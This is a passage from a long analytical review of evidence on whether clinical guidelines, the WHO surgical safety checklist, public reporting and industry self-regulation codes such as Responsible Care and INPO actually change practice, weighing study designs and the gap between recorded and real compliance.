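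Lomas and colleagues concluded that guidelines may predispose doctors to consider changing, but are unlikely to change practice quickly unless someone adds incentives or removes disincentives. That is a broad conclusion to draw from one operation in one province. The study had no comparison group, so caesareans might have risen faster without the statement. Caesareans are also a hard case, because the decision involves the woman and the hospital as well as the doctor. *Retailing Research*, a paper on the use of evidence in childbirth care, accepts that guidelines inform more doctors and make them more favourable to the research, but says that advocates of guidelines still have to show that they change what doctors do. The Ontario study shows that doctors can be widely aware of a guideline, widely agree with it and report changing their practice, yet change almost nothing. It does not show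 how common this is.

### How much recommended care patients receive

*The Quality of Health Care Delivered to Adults in the United States* (McGlynn, Asch and colleagues, 2003) is the best-known study of how often patients receive recommended care across many conditions. The researchers recruited adults by telephone in 12 metropolitan areas and obtained medical records for 6,712 of them. Nurses checked the records against 439 indicators of good care, which the researchers drew from national guidelines and the medical literature and submitted to expert panels. Patients received the recommended care 54.9% of the time.

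Care varied widely around this average. Patients with cataracts received 78.7% of recommended care and those with alcohol dependence 10.5%. Patients received 73.4% of recommended visits and similar interventions, but 18.3% of recommended counselling or education, such as advice to stop smoking. Doctors may not write down some of the advice they give. Only 15% of elderly participants had a flu vaccination noted in any record, while 85% said they had received one. McGlynn's group used interviews to fill some of these gaps, and estimated that another method might have produced scores up to 10 points higher. The analysis included only 37% of eligible adults, which could bias the result in either direction.

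The study counted compliance with many separate recommendations, and a patient can miss several of them and still have a well-controlled condition. Earl Steinberg of Johns Hopkins University rejected the common interpretation that an American patient has a 50–50 chance of adequate treatment, but he agreed that care was considerably worse than it should be. His commentary was reported in California Healthline's *About 55% of U.S. Patients Receive Recommended Care, Rand Study Finds*.

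In *CareTrack*, Runciman, Hunt and colleagues (2012) adapted the method for Australia and got a similar result. They examined the records of 1,154 adults for 2009 and 2010 and found appropriate care at 57% of 35,573 eligible encounters. Compliance ranged from 13% for alcohol dependence to 90% for coronary artery disease, and from 32% to 86% among the busiest practices and hospitals. Doctors used recommended risk assessment tools in only 1% of the encounters that called for them. More than half of the providers the researchers approached refused access to their records, and those who agreed may well have given better care than average.

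A follow-up study of Australian children, covering 2012 and 2013, estimated adherence at 59.8%. The Medical Republic's *Guidelines versus reality* points out that most of the study's indicators rested on consensus, and three in four had no official grade of evidence. Some of the roughly 40% of recommended care that the children did not receive might therefore have done little good.

The newest estimate across many conditions covers Australian care homes in 2021. *The quality of care delivered to residents in long-term care in Australia* (Hibbert, Molloy and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the records of 294 residents in 25 homes and found 53.2% adherence to recommendations. Staff followed 91.6% of recommendations to avoid a harmful or unnecessary action, but only 52.0% of recommendations to do something. Adherence was 61.6% for treatment and 41.8% for monitoring and review. For example, only 1%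 of residents on antidepressants had the recommended monthly check for side effects. McGlynn and colleagues found no such weakness in follow-up care, so monitoring isn't always the part of care where adherence is lowest. All 25 homes were in South Australia and none was private. Staff in care homes also sometimes record care that they didn't give, as happens with the surgical checklist.

These four averages all lie between 53% and 60%, although the studies span two decades. The studies differ too much in their patients, conditions and indicators to show whether adherence improved over that time. The averages are also weak evidence of what guidelines achieve. Doctors would provide much of this care if no guideline existed, and they might provide some of the rest even less often without one.

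Figures for single diseases can look much worse because of how researchers count. In *Gaps in Guideline-Concordant Care in Diabetic Kidney Disease*, published in 2026, only 22.7% of patients had received every recommended component of care. A demanding count like this produces low figures even when each component is fairly common. If a patient is due four checks and each happens 70% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of receiving all four is:

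0.70 × 0.70 × 0.70 × 0.70 ≈ 0.24

The kidney study shows more clearly where care fell short. Doctors had tested only 49.3% of patients for albumin in the urine, an early sign of kidney damage, but 78.9% of those who tested positive were taking the recommended type of drug. Most doctors seem to have acted on the problem once they had found it. The more common failure was not testing for it, much as many surgical patients never have quantitative neuromuscular monitoring.

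### What reminders, teaching and feedback add

There is much more evidence on what efforts to disseminate and implement a guideline add to publishing it. *Effectiveness and efficiency of guideline dissemination and implementation strategies* (Grimshaw, Thomas and colleagues, 2004) reviewed 235 studies containing 309 comparisons. All the studies measured doctors' behaviour or patients' outcomes objectively, which avoids the error in Ontario's surveys. Care improved in 86.6% of the comparisons that reported whether patients received the right treatment. *Is evidence-based implementation of evidence-based care possible?* (2004), a short paper on the same review, puts the median improvement at about 10 percentage points.

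The review's most reliable figures come from trials that randomised whole practices or hospitals, because doctors who work together influence one another:

| Strategy | What it involves | Comparisons | Median improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminders | A prompt to carry out a recommended action | 14 | 14.1 points |
| Educational materials | Distributing printed or similar material | 4 | 8.1 points |
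| Audit and feedback | Measuring doctors' performance and showing them the results | 5 | 7.0 points |
| Packages with outreach | Visits to doctors at work, combined with other measures | 13 | 6.0 points |

The order of the lower three rows means little. Sending doctors educational materials alone is unlikely to work better than sending the materials and a visitor, and the figure for materials alone rests on four comparisons. The trials also addressed different tasks, some much easier than others. The larger effect of reminders is more believable because it rests on more trials and because a reminder reaches the doctor when action is needed. The record-software prompt at Albany Medical Center was followed by an even larger rise, of 21 points, but that hospital had no control group.

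Grimshaw and colleagues judged the studies to be of poor quality overall, and found that packages with more components didn't work better than those with fewer. Only 29.4% of the comparisons reported any economic data. Health service staff interviewed in the UK rarely had a budget for putting guidelines into practice, and thought they could generally afford only educational materials and short lunchtime meetings. Many organisations that adopt a guideline will therefore use the cheapest methods, whether or not those work best.

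Researchers have since run far more trials of audit and feedback. Cochrane's *Audit and feedback*, the latest version of a long-running systematic review, covers 292 randomised studies found in searches up to June 2020. Pooling the 177 that could be combined, the reviewers estimated that feedback increases desired practice by 6.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 8.2). They rated the certainty of the estimate as moderate.

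The median improvement was 2.7 points, lower than the average. About a quarter of the results showed no gain or a decline, and another quarter showed a gain of at least 8.6 points. An organisation that introduces feedback can expect a small improvement, but may see none.

More research on feedback to doctors has not produced larger effects. *Growing Literature, Stagnant Science?* (Ivers, Grimshaw and colleagues, 2014) reports that the median effect in successive Cochrane reviews was 7 points in 2003, 5 in 2006 and 4 in 2012. In their own analysis, the estimated effect had settled by 2003, after 30 trials. Researchers kept testing whether feedback works when they could have tested how to improve it. In nearly half of the studies, doctors received feedback only once, and 61% of studies gave them neither a goal nor a plan for reaching it. Still, 28% of comparisons showed a gain of 10 points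 or more.

The current Cochrane review links larger effects to several features:

- Doctors had more room to improve at the start.
- They received figures on their own patients, not only on their team's.
- The feedback compared them with top performers or a benchmark. Comparison with the average of all colleagues made no significant difference.
- A local colleague whom they already knew championed the effort.
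- They could discuss the results, and had help and a specific plan for acting on them.

Most of this comes from comparing different trials. Trials that used individual figures may also have differed in other ways, such as having better data or keener staff, so the listed features are reasonable to try but not proven to work. Findings on the frequency of feedback, for example, conflict. In 2014 Ivers and colleagues found that frequent feedback worked best, with an estimated effect of 27.6 points when doctors received it up to weekly and 7.5 when they received it once. In the larger Cochrane review, repeated feedback was associated with smaller effects. The Cochrane reviewers also found that adding other measures to feedback increased its effect, whereas the 2004 review had found no benefit.

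In a later randomised trial, one group of doctors received audit and feedback on a guideline about women with a previous caesarean, and another group learned about the guideline from a colleague who was a local opinion leader. *Local opinion leaders* (Flodgren, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) defines such a person as someone others see as credible and trustworthy. The researchers audited all 3,552 cases over 24 months. Feedback made no difference compared with the control group. Where an opinion leader had taught the doctors, 46% more women attempted labour and 85% more gave birth vaginally.

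This result counts against the idea that obstetricians couldn't change, and suggests that a respected colleague can change their practice when a national statement has not. But the result is better than usual for opinion leaders. An early review found some improvement in six of seven trials, but the improvement was both statistically significant and clinically important in only two.

### From percentage points to patients

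Suppose that 1,000 heart attack patients a year in a region should receive a beta-blocker, a drug that slows the heart, and that 550 of them do. The region's hospitals introduce audit and feedback and achieve the average gain of 6.2 points:

1,000 × 0.062 = 62 more patients treated

The number treated rises to 612 out of 1,000, and 388 patients still go without the drug. The hospitals have to include about 16 eligible patients in the programme for each additional one who gets it (1 ÷ 0.062). With the median gain of 2.7 points, 27 additional patients would get the drug instead of 62. Reminders would add 141 if they achieved their median gain of 14.1 points.

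The effect on health is smaller again. McGlynn and colleagues cite evidence that beta-blockers reduce the long-term risk of death after a heart attack by 23%. If 10% of the additional patients would otherwise have died during the period in question, the programme prevents between one and two deaths:

62 × 0.10 × 0.23 ≈ 1.4

No single hospital would notice a gain this small, and only a very large trial could detect it. Across 100,000 patients, it would prevent about 140 deaths. A cheap programme with a small effect can therefore be well worth having, though most of the gap between guideline and practice remains.

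### Why doctors don't follow guidelines they accept

Cabana and colleagues (1999) reviewed surveys of doctors and sorted the barriers to adherence into seven kinds. Doctors may not know that a guideline exists, or may know of it but not what it contains, like the Ontario obstetricians who got a third of the questions wrong. They may disagree with it, doubt that they can carry it out, or doubt that it would help their patients. They may keep practising as before out of habit. External barriers, such as a lack of time, equipment or payment, may stop doctors who want to follow the guideline.

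This list helps explain why the effects of implementation vary so much. A leaflet can make doctors aware of a guideline but can't give them more time with each patient. Reminders help doctors who forget, but probably not those who disagree. In a Dutch evaluation of diabetes care, 84% of family doctors agreed that patients should have their feet inspected every year, but only 44% said they were working to that standard. Most of the doctors who fell short therefore didn't need persuading. Hibbert and colleagues suggest that low adherence in Australian care homes partly reflects too few nurses and poor access to doctors and pharmacists, problems that feedback to the existing staff would not fix.

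Cabana's categories are less helpful for predicting which barrier matters most in a given place. Doctors surveyed about their own behaviour may blame lack of time before habit, much as the ambulatory anaesthetists blamed equipment and cost. To choose the right remedy, an organisation has to look at what happens in its own wards and clinics.

### Beta-blockers after a heart attack

Giving beta-blockers for heart attacks is the best-known example of a recommendation that went from patchy to nearly universal use. Good evidence and official advice had not been enough to achieve this. In the records that McGlynn and colleagues collected around 1999, only 45% of people who came in with a heart attack received a beta-blocker, although the drugs were inexpensive and reduced the risk of death both in the first week and later.

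By then, the National Committee for Quality Assurance (NCQA), which accredits American health plans, had begun to publish a measure of the same practice. From 1996 it reported the share of each plan's eligible heart attack patients who were prescribed a beta-blocker around the time they left hospital. The average rose from a little over 60% to more than 90% in under a decade. NCQA retired the measure in 2007 because nearly all plans scored so highly that it no longer distinguished between them.

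NCQA's average was already well above 45% when McGlynn's group did its study, but the two figures cover different people. NCQA counted members of health plans that reported data and excluded patients who had a medical reason to avoid the drug. McGlynn's sample came from the general population, included relatively few heart attacks and relied on what doctors had written in the records. The near-universal uptake was therefore measured only among the patients NCQA counted, and other Americans may have fared worse.

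Trials and guidelines established that most heart attack patients should receive the drug, and without that agreement health plans would have had good reason to dispute the measure. But roughly four in ten eligible patients were still not receiving it when NCQA began to publish results, which let plan managers and the employers who bought their insurance compare plans. Most of the later rise in prescribing probably came from this scrutiny and from the reminders and discharge routines that hospitals introduced in response. Prescribing might have kept rising without the measure, as oximeter use was already rising before the ASA acted, and there is no comparison group of similar plans that had the guideline but not the measure.

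The US Veterans Health Administration provides better evidence for separating the effect of measurement from that of guidelines. In the mid-1990s this public health system reorganised, began to measure its quality of care closely, and held managers accountable for the results. *Audit, Feedback, and Behaviour Change* (Ivers and Foy, 2025) reports that within five years its patients were receiving better care than a national sample on a broad range of measures. The lead was greatest in the areas the system had actively monitored. Guidelines existed for the other areas too, so their presence can't explain the difference. Managers may have chosen to monitor the practices that were easiest to improve, but the pattern is still decent evidence that measurement improves care beyond what a guideline does alone.

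Beta-blockers were also unusually well suited to this approach. The recommendation called for one prescription at a predictable moment, which a health plan could find in pharmacy records, and few people disputed the benefit. Counselling a smoker or reviewing an antidepressant every month is harder to count, and clinicians can more easily record it without doing it properly. Ivers and Foy warn that feedback can lead people to manipulate data to appear to meet a target, or to neglect more important care that is not being measured.

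NCQA's original measure also counted patients who left hospital with a prescription but stopped taking the drug a month later. NCQA therefore added a second measure, which tracked whether patients were still receiving the drug six months after the heart attack.

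## The surgical safety checklist: wide use, uncertain effect

The World Health Organization (WHO) launched the surgical safety checklist in June 2008. It consists mostly of short conversations, and few hospital records show whether a surgical team had them properly, whereas pharmacy records show whether a patient received a beta-blocker. Hospitals in many countries adopted the checklist within a few years, and some report using it in virtually every operation. But observers in operating theatres usually see teams skip a substantial part of it, and researchers disagree about how many deaths it prevents.

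### Three pauses during an operation

The checklist has 19 items, which the team confirms aloud at three points:

- Sign in comes before the anaesthetic. At least a nurse and an anaesthetist confirm that the patient has verified their identity, the operation, its site and their consent, and that someone has marked the site. They check that the pulse oximeter works, whether the patient has allergies or a difficult airway, and whether they are ready for heavy bleeding.
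- Time out comes just before the first cut. Everyone in the room gives their name and role, and the team confirms the patient, the site and the procedure. The surgeon describes the critical steps, the likely duration and the expected blood loss, and the anaesthetist and nurses raise their own concerns. The team also confirms that the patient has had any necessary antibiotics within the past hour and that the essential scans are on display.
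- Sign out comes before the patient leaves the room. A nurse reads out the name of the procedure, confirms the counts of needles, sponges and instruments, checks the labels on specimens and asks about equipment problems. The surgeon, anaesthetist and nurse then go over their main concerns for the patient's recovery.

The WHO provided the checklist and supporting materials for free, according to Harvard School of Public Health's *Hospital sites demonstrate surgical safety checklist drops deaths and complications*. Only two items need costly supplies, the pulse oximeter and the antibiotics, and all eight hospitals that first tested the checklist already had both. Each hospital took between a week and a month to introduce it. A hospital can therefore adopt the checklist by printing a form and announcing a policy, which makes it easy to adopt without changing much in practice.

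### The eight-hospital study

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) tested the checklist in Toronto, Seattle, London, Auckland, Amman, New Delhi, Manila and Ifakara, Tanzania. It compared 3,733 patients who had surgery before the checklist was introduced with 3,955 who had surgery afterwards in the same operating rooms. Deaths in hospital within 30 days fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and major complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. The fall in deaths was clearest in the four poorer countries, from 2.1% to 1.0%. In the four richer countries, deaths fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could be due to chance.

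The study had no control group. Haynes and colleagues thought they could not randomise operating rooms within a hospital, because staff would carry the new habits from one room to the next. The study took less than a year, so a gradual improvement in surgery is unlikely to explain such a large change. A Hawthorne effect, in which people do better because they know someone is studying them, is harder to exclude. The results held whether or not a data collector was in the room, but the teams knew about the study either way.

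It is also unclear how the checklist saved lives. The researchers tracked six safety steps, such as giving antibiotics on time and counting sponges. Patients received all six in 34.2% of cases before the checklist and 56.7% after it. At one hospital, the share of patients who got timely antibiotics rose from 30% to 96%, which could explain why surgical infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. But at another hospital, staff already performed all six steps for 94% of patients and continued to do so, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. That drop may have come from the introductions and briefings, which the researchers could not measure, or from something unrelated to the checklist.

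Governments adopted the checklist without waiting for an explanation of its effect. By January 2009 the United Kingdom, Ireland, Jordan and the Philippines had set up national programmes, according to Harvard Gazette's *Surgical safety checklist drops deaths and complications by more than one third* (2009). *WHO Surgical Checklist and Its Practical Application in Plastic Surgery* describes a safety alert that required every hospital in England and Wales to introduce the checklist by February 2010.

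### Ontario's reporting rule

From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly the percentage of operations in which they used a surgical checklist. Each hospital supplied its own figure, typically by designating a coordinator, often an operating-room nurse, to decide whether the team had completed the checklist. Hospitals across the province reported 92% compliance for April to June 2010 and at least 98% throughout the next three years.

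Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals during three-month periods before and after each hospital adopted a checklist. The death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant. No single hospital had a significant change in its death rate.

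The study was large enough to rule out a reduction in deaths close to the halving that Haynes and colleagues reported, but it does not show that the checklist had no effect. After adjustment for differences between patients, the odds of death were 9% lower with the checklist, with a confidence interval from 20% lower to 3% higher. If the fall from 0.71% to 0.65% was real, it amounts to six fewer deaths per 10,000 operations, which would be a worthwhile benefit from such a simple measure. Most of the operations were day surgery, and a fifth were on eyes, so there were few deaths to prevent. Among patients who stayed in hospital, who were at greater risk, deaths fell from 1.71% to 1.58%, which was also not statistically significant.

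### Too weak, or not really used

One explanation for the Ontario result is that the checklist has little effect and the early studies exaggerated it. Urbach and colleagues point out that thousands of hospitals adopted checklists, so some would have improved by chance, and that those with good results were more likely to publish them. They also noted that no randomised trial had shown a benefit, but this is now out of date. PSNet's *Mortality trends after voluntary checklist based surgical safety collaborative*, a summary on a US government patient-safety site, refers to randomised trials in which checklists reduced complications and deaths, though it describes the results of ordinary use as mixed. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, also found mixed results. A later review, *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse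 Outcomes*, covered 13 studies published up to 2021, none of them randomised, so it could not establish whether checklists caused any improvement.

The rival explanation is that Ontario's hospitals ticked the boxes without having the conversations. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely* reports that Lucian Leape of Harvard, who wrote the editorial accompanying the Ontario study, doubted the near-perfect compliance figures. A rebuttal published by Longwoods attacked the study's methods and warned that publishing it might harm patients. Two of the rebuttal's writers had led the Toronto part of the WHO study, and one had helped introduce the checklist across Canada, so they had a stake in whether the checklist worked.

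Urbach and colleagues accept that poor adherence may explain their result. The province did not require formal team training before reporting began, although 97 of the 101 hospitals ran an educational programme or made some other special effort. The paper also cites a Dutch hospital where teams fully completed a compulsory checklist in only 39% of operations. The odds of death there fell by about three-quarters among patients whose teams completed it, but did not fall among the rest. This difference is probably misleading as evidence for completing the checklist, because a team rushing to save a bleeding patient is more likely to skip it, and that patient is more likely to die anyway.

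### What observers saw

For *Compliance and quality in administration of a surgical safety checklist*, Vogts, Hannam and colleagues watched 100 operations at a New Zealand hospital. Two of the researchers had worked on the Auckland part of the WHO study, so they were unlikely to be hostile to the checklist. The first two columns of figures below come from a summary of their results in *Compliance of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist at a Pediatric Surgical Unit*, and the last column is the product of the first two.

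| Pause | Operations in which the team held it | Items covered when the team held it | Items covered across all operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign in | 99 of 100 | 56% | 55% |
| Time out | 94 of 100 | 69% | 65% |
| Sign out | 2 of 100 | 40% | 1% |

If this hospital counted an operation as compliant whenever the team started the checklist, it could truthfully report 99%. If each pause had the same number of items, its teams covered about 40% of the checklist:

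(55 + 65 + 1) ÷ 3 ≈ 40

A reported rate near 100% can therefore be accurate and still be weak evidence of what the team did. The New Zealand pattern is fairly typical. *Compliance and Surgical Team Perceptions of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist*, a systematic review, found that teams started the checklist in more than 90% of operations but performed the sign out in less than half. Teams may skip the sign out most often because the operation is over by then and people are starting to leave or clean up.

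Salgado, Barber and Danic used audio recordings to check compliance at a US hospital that had reported a rate of 97.6%. According to Patient Safety Solutions' *Another Way to Verify Checklist Compliance* (2017), they found that teams precisely executed the checklist 73.6% of the time. That figure must be some kind of average score rather than the share of operations in which teams covered every item, because teams asked about equipment problems in only 22% of operations and confirmed the counts of instruments, sponges and needles in only 43%. Recordings also miss whatever staff do silently. A nurse may well have counted the sponges without announcing it, so that the count was done but the team didn't confirm it together.

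Staff can also go through the checklist without paying attention. *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado* (Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues, 2015) reports 854 observations from ten hospitals in the state, where hospitals had described checklists as standard practice. Only 71% of observers reported that physicians took an active part, and 9% said that most of the team did not pay attention. Teams were consistently poor at discussing the expected blood loss and the anaesthetist's concerns. These items require someone to think about the particular patient, unlike confirming a name, which a team can do by reading a wristband.

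Counting only fully completed checklists can make performance look worse than it is, as with the all-or-nothing count in diabetic kidney care. If a team covers each of the 19 items 95% of the time and its lapses are independent, it will complete the whole list in only 38% of operations, so the Dutch figure of 39% could describe quite conscientious teams. An evaluation for AHRQ (2024), the US health research agency, used a less strict measure. Its observers judged that teams covered at least 80% of items in about half of operations.

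It seems very likely that many Ontario teams also performed only part of the checklist, but this does not fully explain why Ontario's results were so much weaker than those of the WHO study. At the eight original hospitals, 43% of patients still missed at least one of the six tracked steps after the hospitals introduced the checklist, yet deaths nearly halved. Training does not guarantee success either. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved* includes a US study of 6,935 patients whose surgical teams received training, monitoring and coaching. Infections after bowel surgery fell by half, but overall deaths went from 0.9% to 1.0%. The study was too small to detect a modest fall in deaths, but it was probably large enough to detect a halving.

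### South Carolina's voluntary programme

South Carolina offers a better test, because researchers could compare hospitals that put different amounts of work into the same programme. The state's hospital association and Ariadne Labs, a health research centre, invited every hospital in the state to join the twelve-step programme. Hospitals adapted the checklist to local needs, tried it on a small scale, and then observed and coached their teams, according to the Harvard Gazette's *South Carolina hospitals see major drop in post surgical deaths*. By the end of 2013, 14 hospitals, which together performed nearly 40% of the state's inpatient surgery, had completed the programme.

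Haynes led the evaluation, *Mortality Trends After a Voluntary Checklist-based Surgical Safety Collaborative* (2017). Between 2010 and 2013, deaths within 30 days of inpatient surgery fell from 3.38% to 2.84% at the 14 hospitals and went from 3.50% to 3.71% at the other 44. The researchers used a difference-in-differences analysis, which subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the programme group:

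(2.84 − 3.38) − (3.71 − 3.50) = −0.75 percentage points

After statistical adjustment, this was a relative difference of 22%. Death rates in the two groups had followed similar trends before the programme began.

However, the 14 hospitals selected themselves. A hospital that finishes a twelve-step voluntary programme probably has capable managers and cooperative surgeons, and it may have been improving in other ways. Cardiovascular Business reports that hospitals that finished were more likely to have appointed a physician to champion the checklist and to have attended team training. It also reports that the researchers could not measure how teams used the checklist in the operating room, so no one knows whether teams at those hospitals had better conversations. Haynes had also led the original study and had reason to hope for a good result.

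The South Carolina result still suggests that implementation matters, since training was open to all the hospitals and the gains appeared only where staff completed the programme. It is weaker evidence for the checklist itself, because coaching and a committed surgeon might have helped without it. The most plausible conclusion from these studies is that the checklist reduces deaths modestly when a hospital puts effort into using it, and very little when the hospital only requires staff to fill in the form.

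### Reporting rules and nominal adoption

Public reporting had worked well for beta-blockers, where a health plan could raise its score only by getting more patients a prescription. An Ontario hospital could raise its checklist score by training its teams or by telling the coordinator to make sure every form was complete. The paperwork produced the same published score with much less work. No one needed to lie, just as Ontario's obstetricians had not necessarily lied when they underreported their caesareans. Reporting rules probably encouraged nominal adoption here, though Urbach and colleagues had no observations from inside Ontario's operating rooms to confirm this. Such rules aren't the only cause, because individual hospitals that audited themselves also found a large gap between recorded and actual use of the checklist.

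A more informative rule would have required hospitals to report each pause separately, which would have exposed a missing sign out immediately. It would also have had outside observers record, for a sample of operations, which items the team covered, who was present and whether everyone stopped work. Unannounced visits or audio recordings would make it harder for teams to change their behavior because they were being observed. *Reality check of using the surgical safety checklist* (Sendlhofer, Lumenta and colleagues, 2018) describes how independent observers at a university hospital in Austria followed teams through all three pauses on selected days and rated them on a four-point scale.

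Measuring each item also shows whether attempts to improve are working. Jain and co-authors assigned each item to a particular team member and provided a memory aid, and the share of items observed to be completed rose from under 30% to 77%. A children's hospital described by ECRI (2014), a US patient-safety organisation, raised adherence from 30% to 96% of operations over two years by adapting the checklist and making clear who should do what. Hospitals have to keep measuring, because the habit can fade quickly. At a British pilot hospital described in *Practical challenges of introducing WHO surgical checklist*, use of the checklist fell within a month of the study ending.

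## Industrial safety codes and management-system certificates

Companies can adopt a safety code on paper without following it. Two American industries wrote their own safety codes after disasters but enforced them differently. Chemical manufacturers assessed their own compliance, and those that signed up reduced their toxic emissions no faster than other firms. Nuclear operators had inspectors examine every plant, which probably made the plants safer, though this is hard to prove. Companies in any industry can pay an outside auditor to certify that they meet an ISO management standard. Certified firms tend to perform better than others, partly because better-run firms are more likely to seek certification.

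### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American public came to distrust the whole chemical industry, and the share with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990 (King and Lenox, 2000, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*). People who lived more than a few miles from a plant did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so no company could repair its reputation alone. Nash compared the environmental codes of American trade associations and found that they have emerged only in industries that the public and government distrust.

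In 1989, the Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA), whose roughly 180 members made most of the industry's output, launched Responsible Care, which every member had to adopt. Its six codes listed more than 100 management practices covering pollution, accidents, workers' health, transport, customers' use of chemicals and relations with neighbours. The codes specified which activities companies had to carry out but not what results they had to achieve. For example, the pollution code required continuing reductions in waste and releases but set no amount, so a company could comply by redesigning a production process or by using less paper in its offices.

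Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the CMA a report signed by its chief executive. No outsider had to check it. The CMA relied on advice, meetings and embarrassment, an approach one of its board members called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". It could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but had never done so by the time of King and Lenox's study. Competition law also limits how far rival companies may punish one another.

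Economists would expect such a programme to attract free riders, because a better reputation for the industry benefits every chemical company, including those that do nothing to earn it. A company that joins but makes little effort also gains some protection, because it can cite its membership as evidence of care after an accident. Other scholars think that peer pressure, shared values and the exchange of know-how can change behaviour without formal penalties. King and Lenox tested which view was right.

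### Emissions of members and non-members

Since 1987 the US Environmental Protection Agency has collected reports from individual factories on their toxic releases. King and Lenox used the reports for 1987 to 1996 from 3,606 chemical facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms. Only 130 of these firms took part in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the facilities.

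Because a pound of one chemical can do far more harm than a pound of another, the researchers weighted 246 chemicals by the size of accidental spill a company must report. A pound of a chemical with a one-pound threshold counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol, which has a 5,000-pound threshold. They then predicted each facility's emissions from its number of employees and type of product, and scored it by how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction. A firm's score was the average of its facilities' scores, weighted by facility size.

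In 1990, members polluted more than non-members of similar size in the same line of business. Members were also larger, better known and more concentrated in the more polluting branches of the industry. Heavily polluting firms may have joined for protection or because they had the most to learn, but it isn't possible to tell which from the data.

Members' scores then improved more slowly than those of non-members. The difference was small, at 0.045 points a year on a scale where the standard deviation between firms was 0.8, and it was no longer statistically significant when the researchers controlled for all fixed differences between firms. This second test is weak because it relies on the few firms that joined late or left early. The results are decent evidence that Responsible Care did not speed up members' improvement, and much weaker evidence that it slowed it down.

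Total toxicity-weighted emissions from the industry fell by nearly half over the decade, so a member could truthfully point to a large improvement. But non-members improved too. After 1990 their annual rate of reduction was 10.8 percentage points higher than before. The corresponding change for members was 9.1 points smaller:

10.8 − 9.1 = 1.7 percentage points

The contrast is less stark among individual facilities than among firms. Members' facilities did speed up, by 5.7 points, but other facilities sped up more, by 13.1 points.

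There are several possible objections to the study. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully in 1990, which would have made them look dirtier than they were. Responsible Care may also have helped by drawing attention to non-members, in which case comparing members with them would hide some of its benefit. King and Lenox raise this possibility, but the public emissions reports could have put pressure on non-members without the programme. A more serious limitation is that the study measured routine emissions, whereas Bhopal was an accident. Serious accidents are too rare to compare in this way, so the programme's codes on process safety and emergencies may have done more good than its pollution code.

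The association later tightened the programme. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that the association responded to the research by pointing out that it had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification. King and Lenox's emissions data end in 1996, so they show only how the programme performed when companies checked their own compliance.

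### Inspections of nuclear plants

The US nuclear industry reacted differently to its own disaster, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Electricity companies then founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants. Membership is voluntary, but every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs, as Camacho (2026) reports in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*.

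INPO collects data from each plant year-round, including individual components' performance, power output and the number of unplanned events. Managers can compare reactors with one another, or their own plants with the rest of the industry. Inspectors also visit periodically. If a visit or the data show a large enough gap, INPO writes up an "area for improvement", as one of its executives explains in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026).

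INPO rates each plant and shares the ratings with the industry's chief executives, but not with the public. The executives meet several times a year and must attend the meeting where they discuss the evaluations, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). The chairman of one large electricity company told the journal that he always knew what was going on at his two reactors but knew less about two of his coal-fired units. A poor rating therefore reaches an executive who has the authority to spend money on the problem, and peers whose opinion he cares about see it too.

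Poor performance can also cost money. Camacho reports that insurers use INPO's practices as a key reference when they decide whether to cover a reactor and at what premium. Devanney claims in *Why is INPO far more effective* that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. He is a blogger with a low opinion of government regulators, so the claim needs better support, but the incentive he describes is real. Under the US Price-Anderson Act, reactor owners share the cost of a large accident at any one plant, so each has a financial reason to want the others inspected. They also fear that one accident could turn the public against them all.

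The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government regulator, can penalise a plant that ignores INPO. King and Lenox note that INPO has twice passed its assessment of a plant to the NRC, which then carried out its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown. Although such referrals are rare, the possibility of another gives plant managers a reason to listen to INPO. The chemical association had no similar arrangement with a regulator.

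The evidence that INPO improved safety is suggestive but limited. The country has had no comparable accident since 1979. Severe accidents are so rare, though, that a long run without one could be luck. If they happened at random once every 20 years on average, the chance of none in 47 years would be:

e^(−47/20) ≈ 0.10

A one-in-ten chance is low enough to make the clean record encouraging. But the NRC also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, and the record can't show how much each body contributed.

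Reliability is easier to measure because unexpected reactor shutdowns are much more common than meltdowns. Camacho cites 1998 research from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that modelled INPO's effects and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. No group of American plants operated without INPO for comparison, but the modelled result still suggests why owners cooperate. According to an INPO executive, recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, so INPO's advice can pay for itself.

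Officials praise INPO highly, but outsiders can't check its confidential evaluations. The NRC's chair told Camacho that INPO's process was far more intrusive than anything the NRC does. The chair has also cited the industry's strong safety culture to justify plans for fewer government inspections, so he has an interest in INPO's good reputation. If those plans go ahead, INPO would do more of the oversight with a weaker regulatory threat behind it.

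INPO may also find it harder to recruit newcomers. Nine companies are taking part in a US government pilot programme for new types of reactor, and only one has joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Another said it was too early to commit because it did not yet know how the NRC would oversee small commercial reactors. Others may still join, since most would-be developers are years from producing electricity and several more are in talks with INPO. But a start-up that has never run a reactor has not seen the benefits that established utilities have, and may regard INPO mainly as extra bureaucracy.

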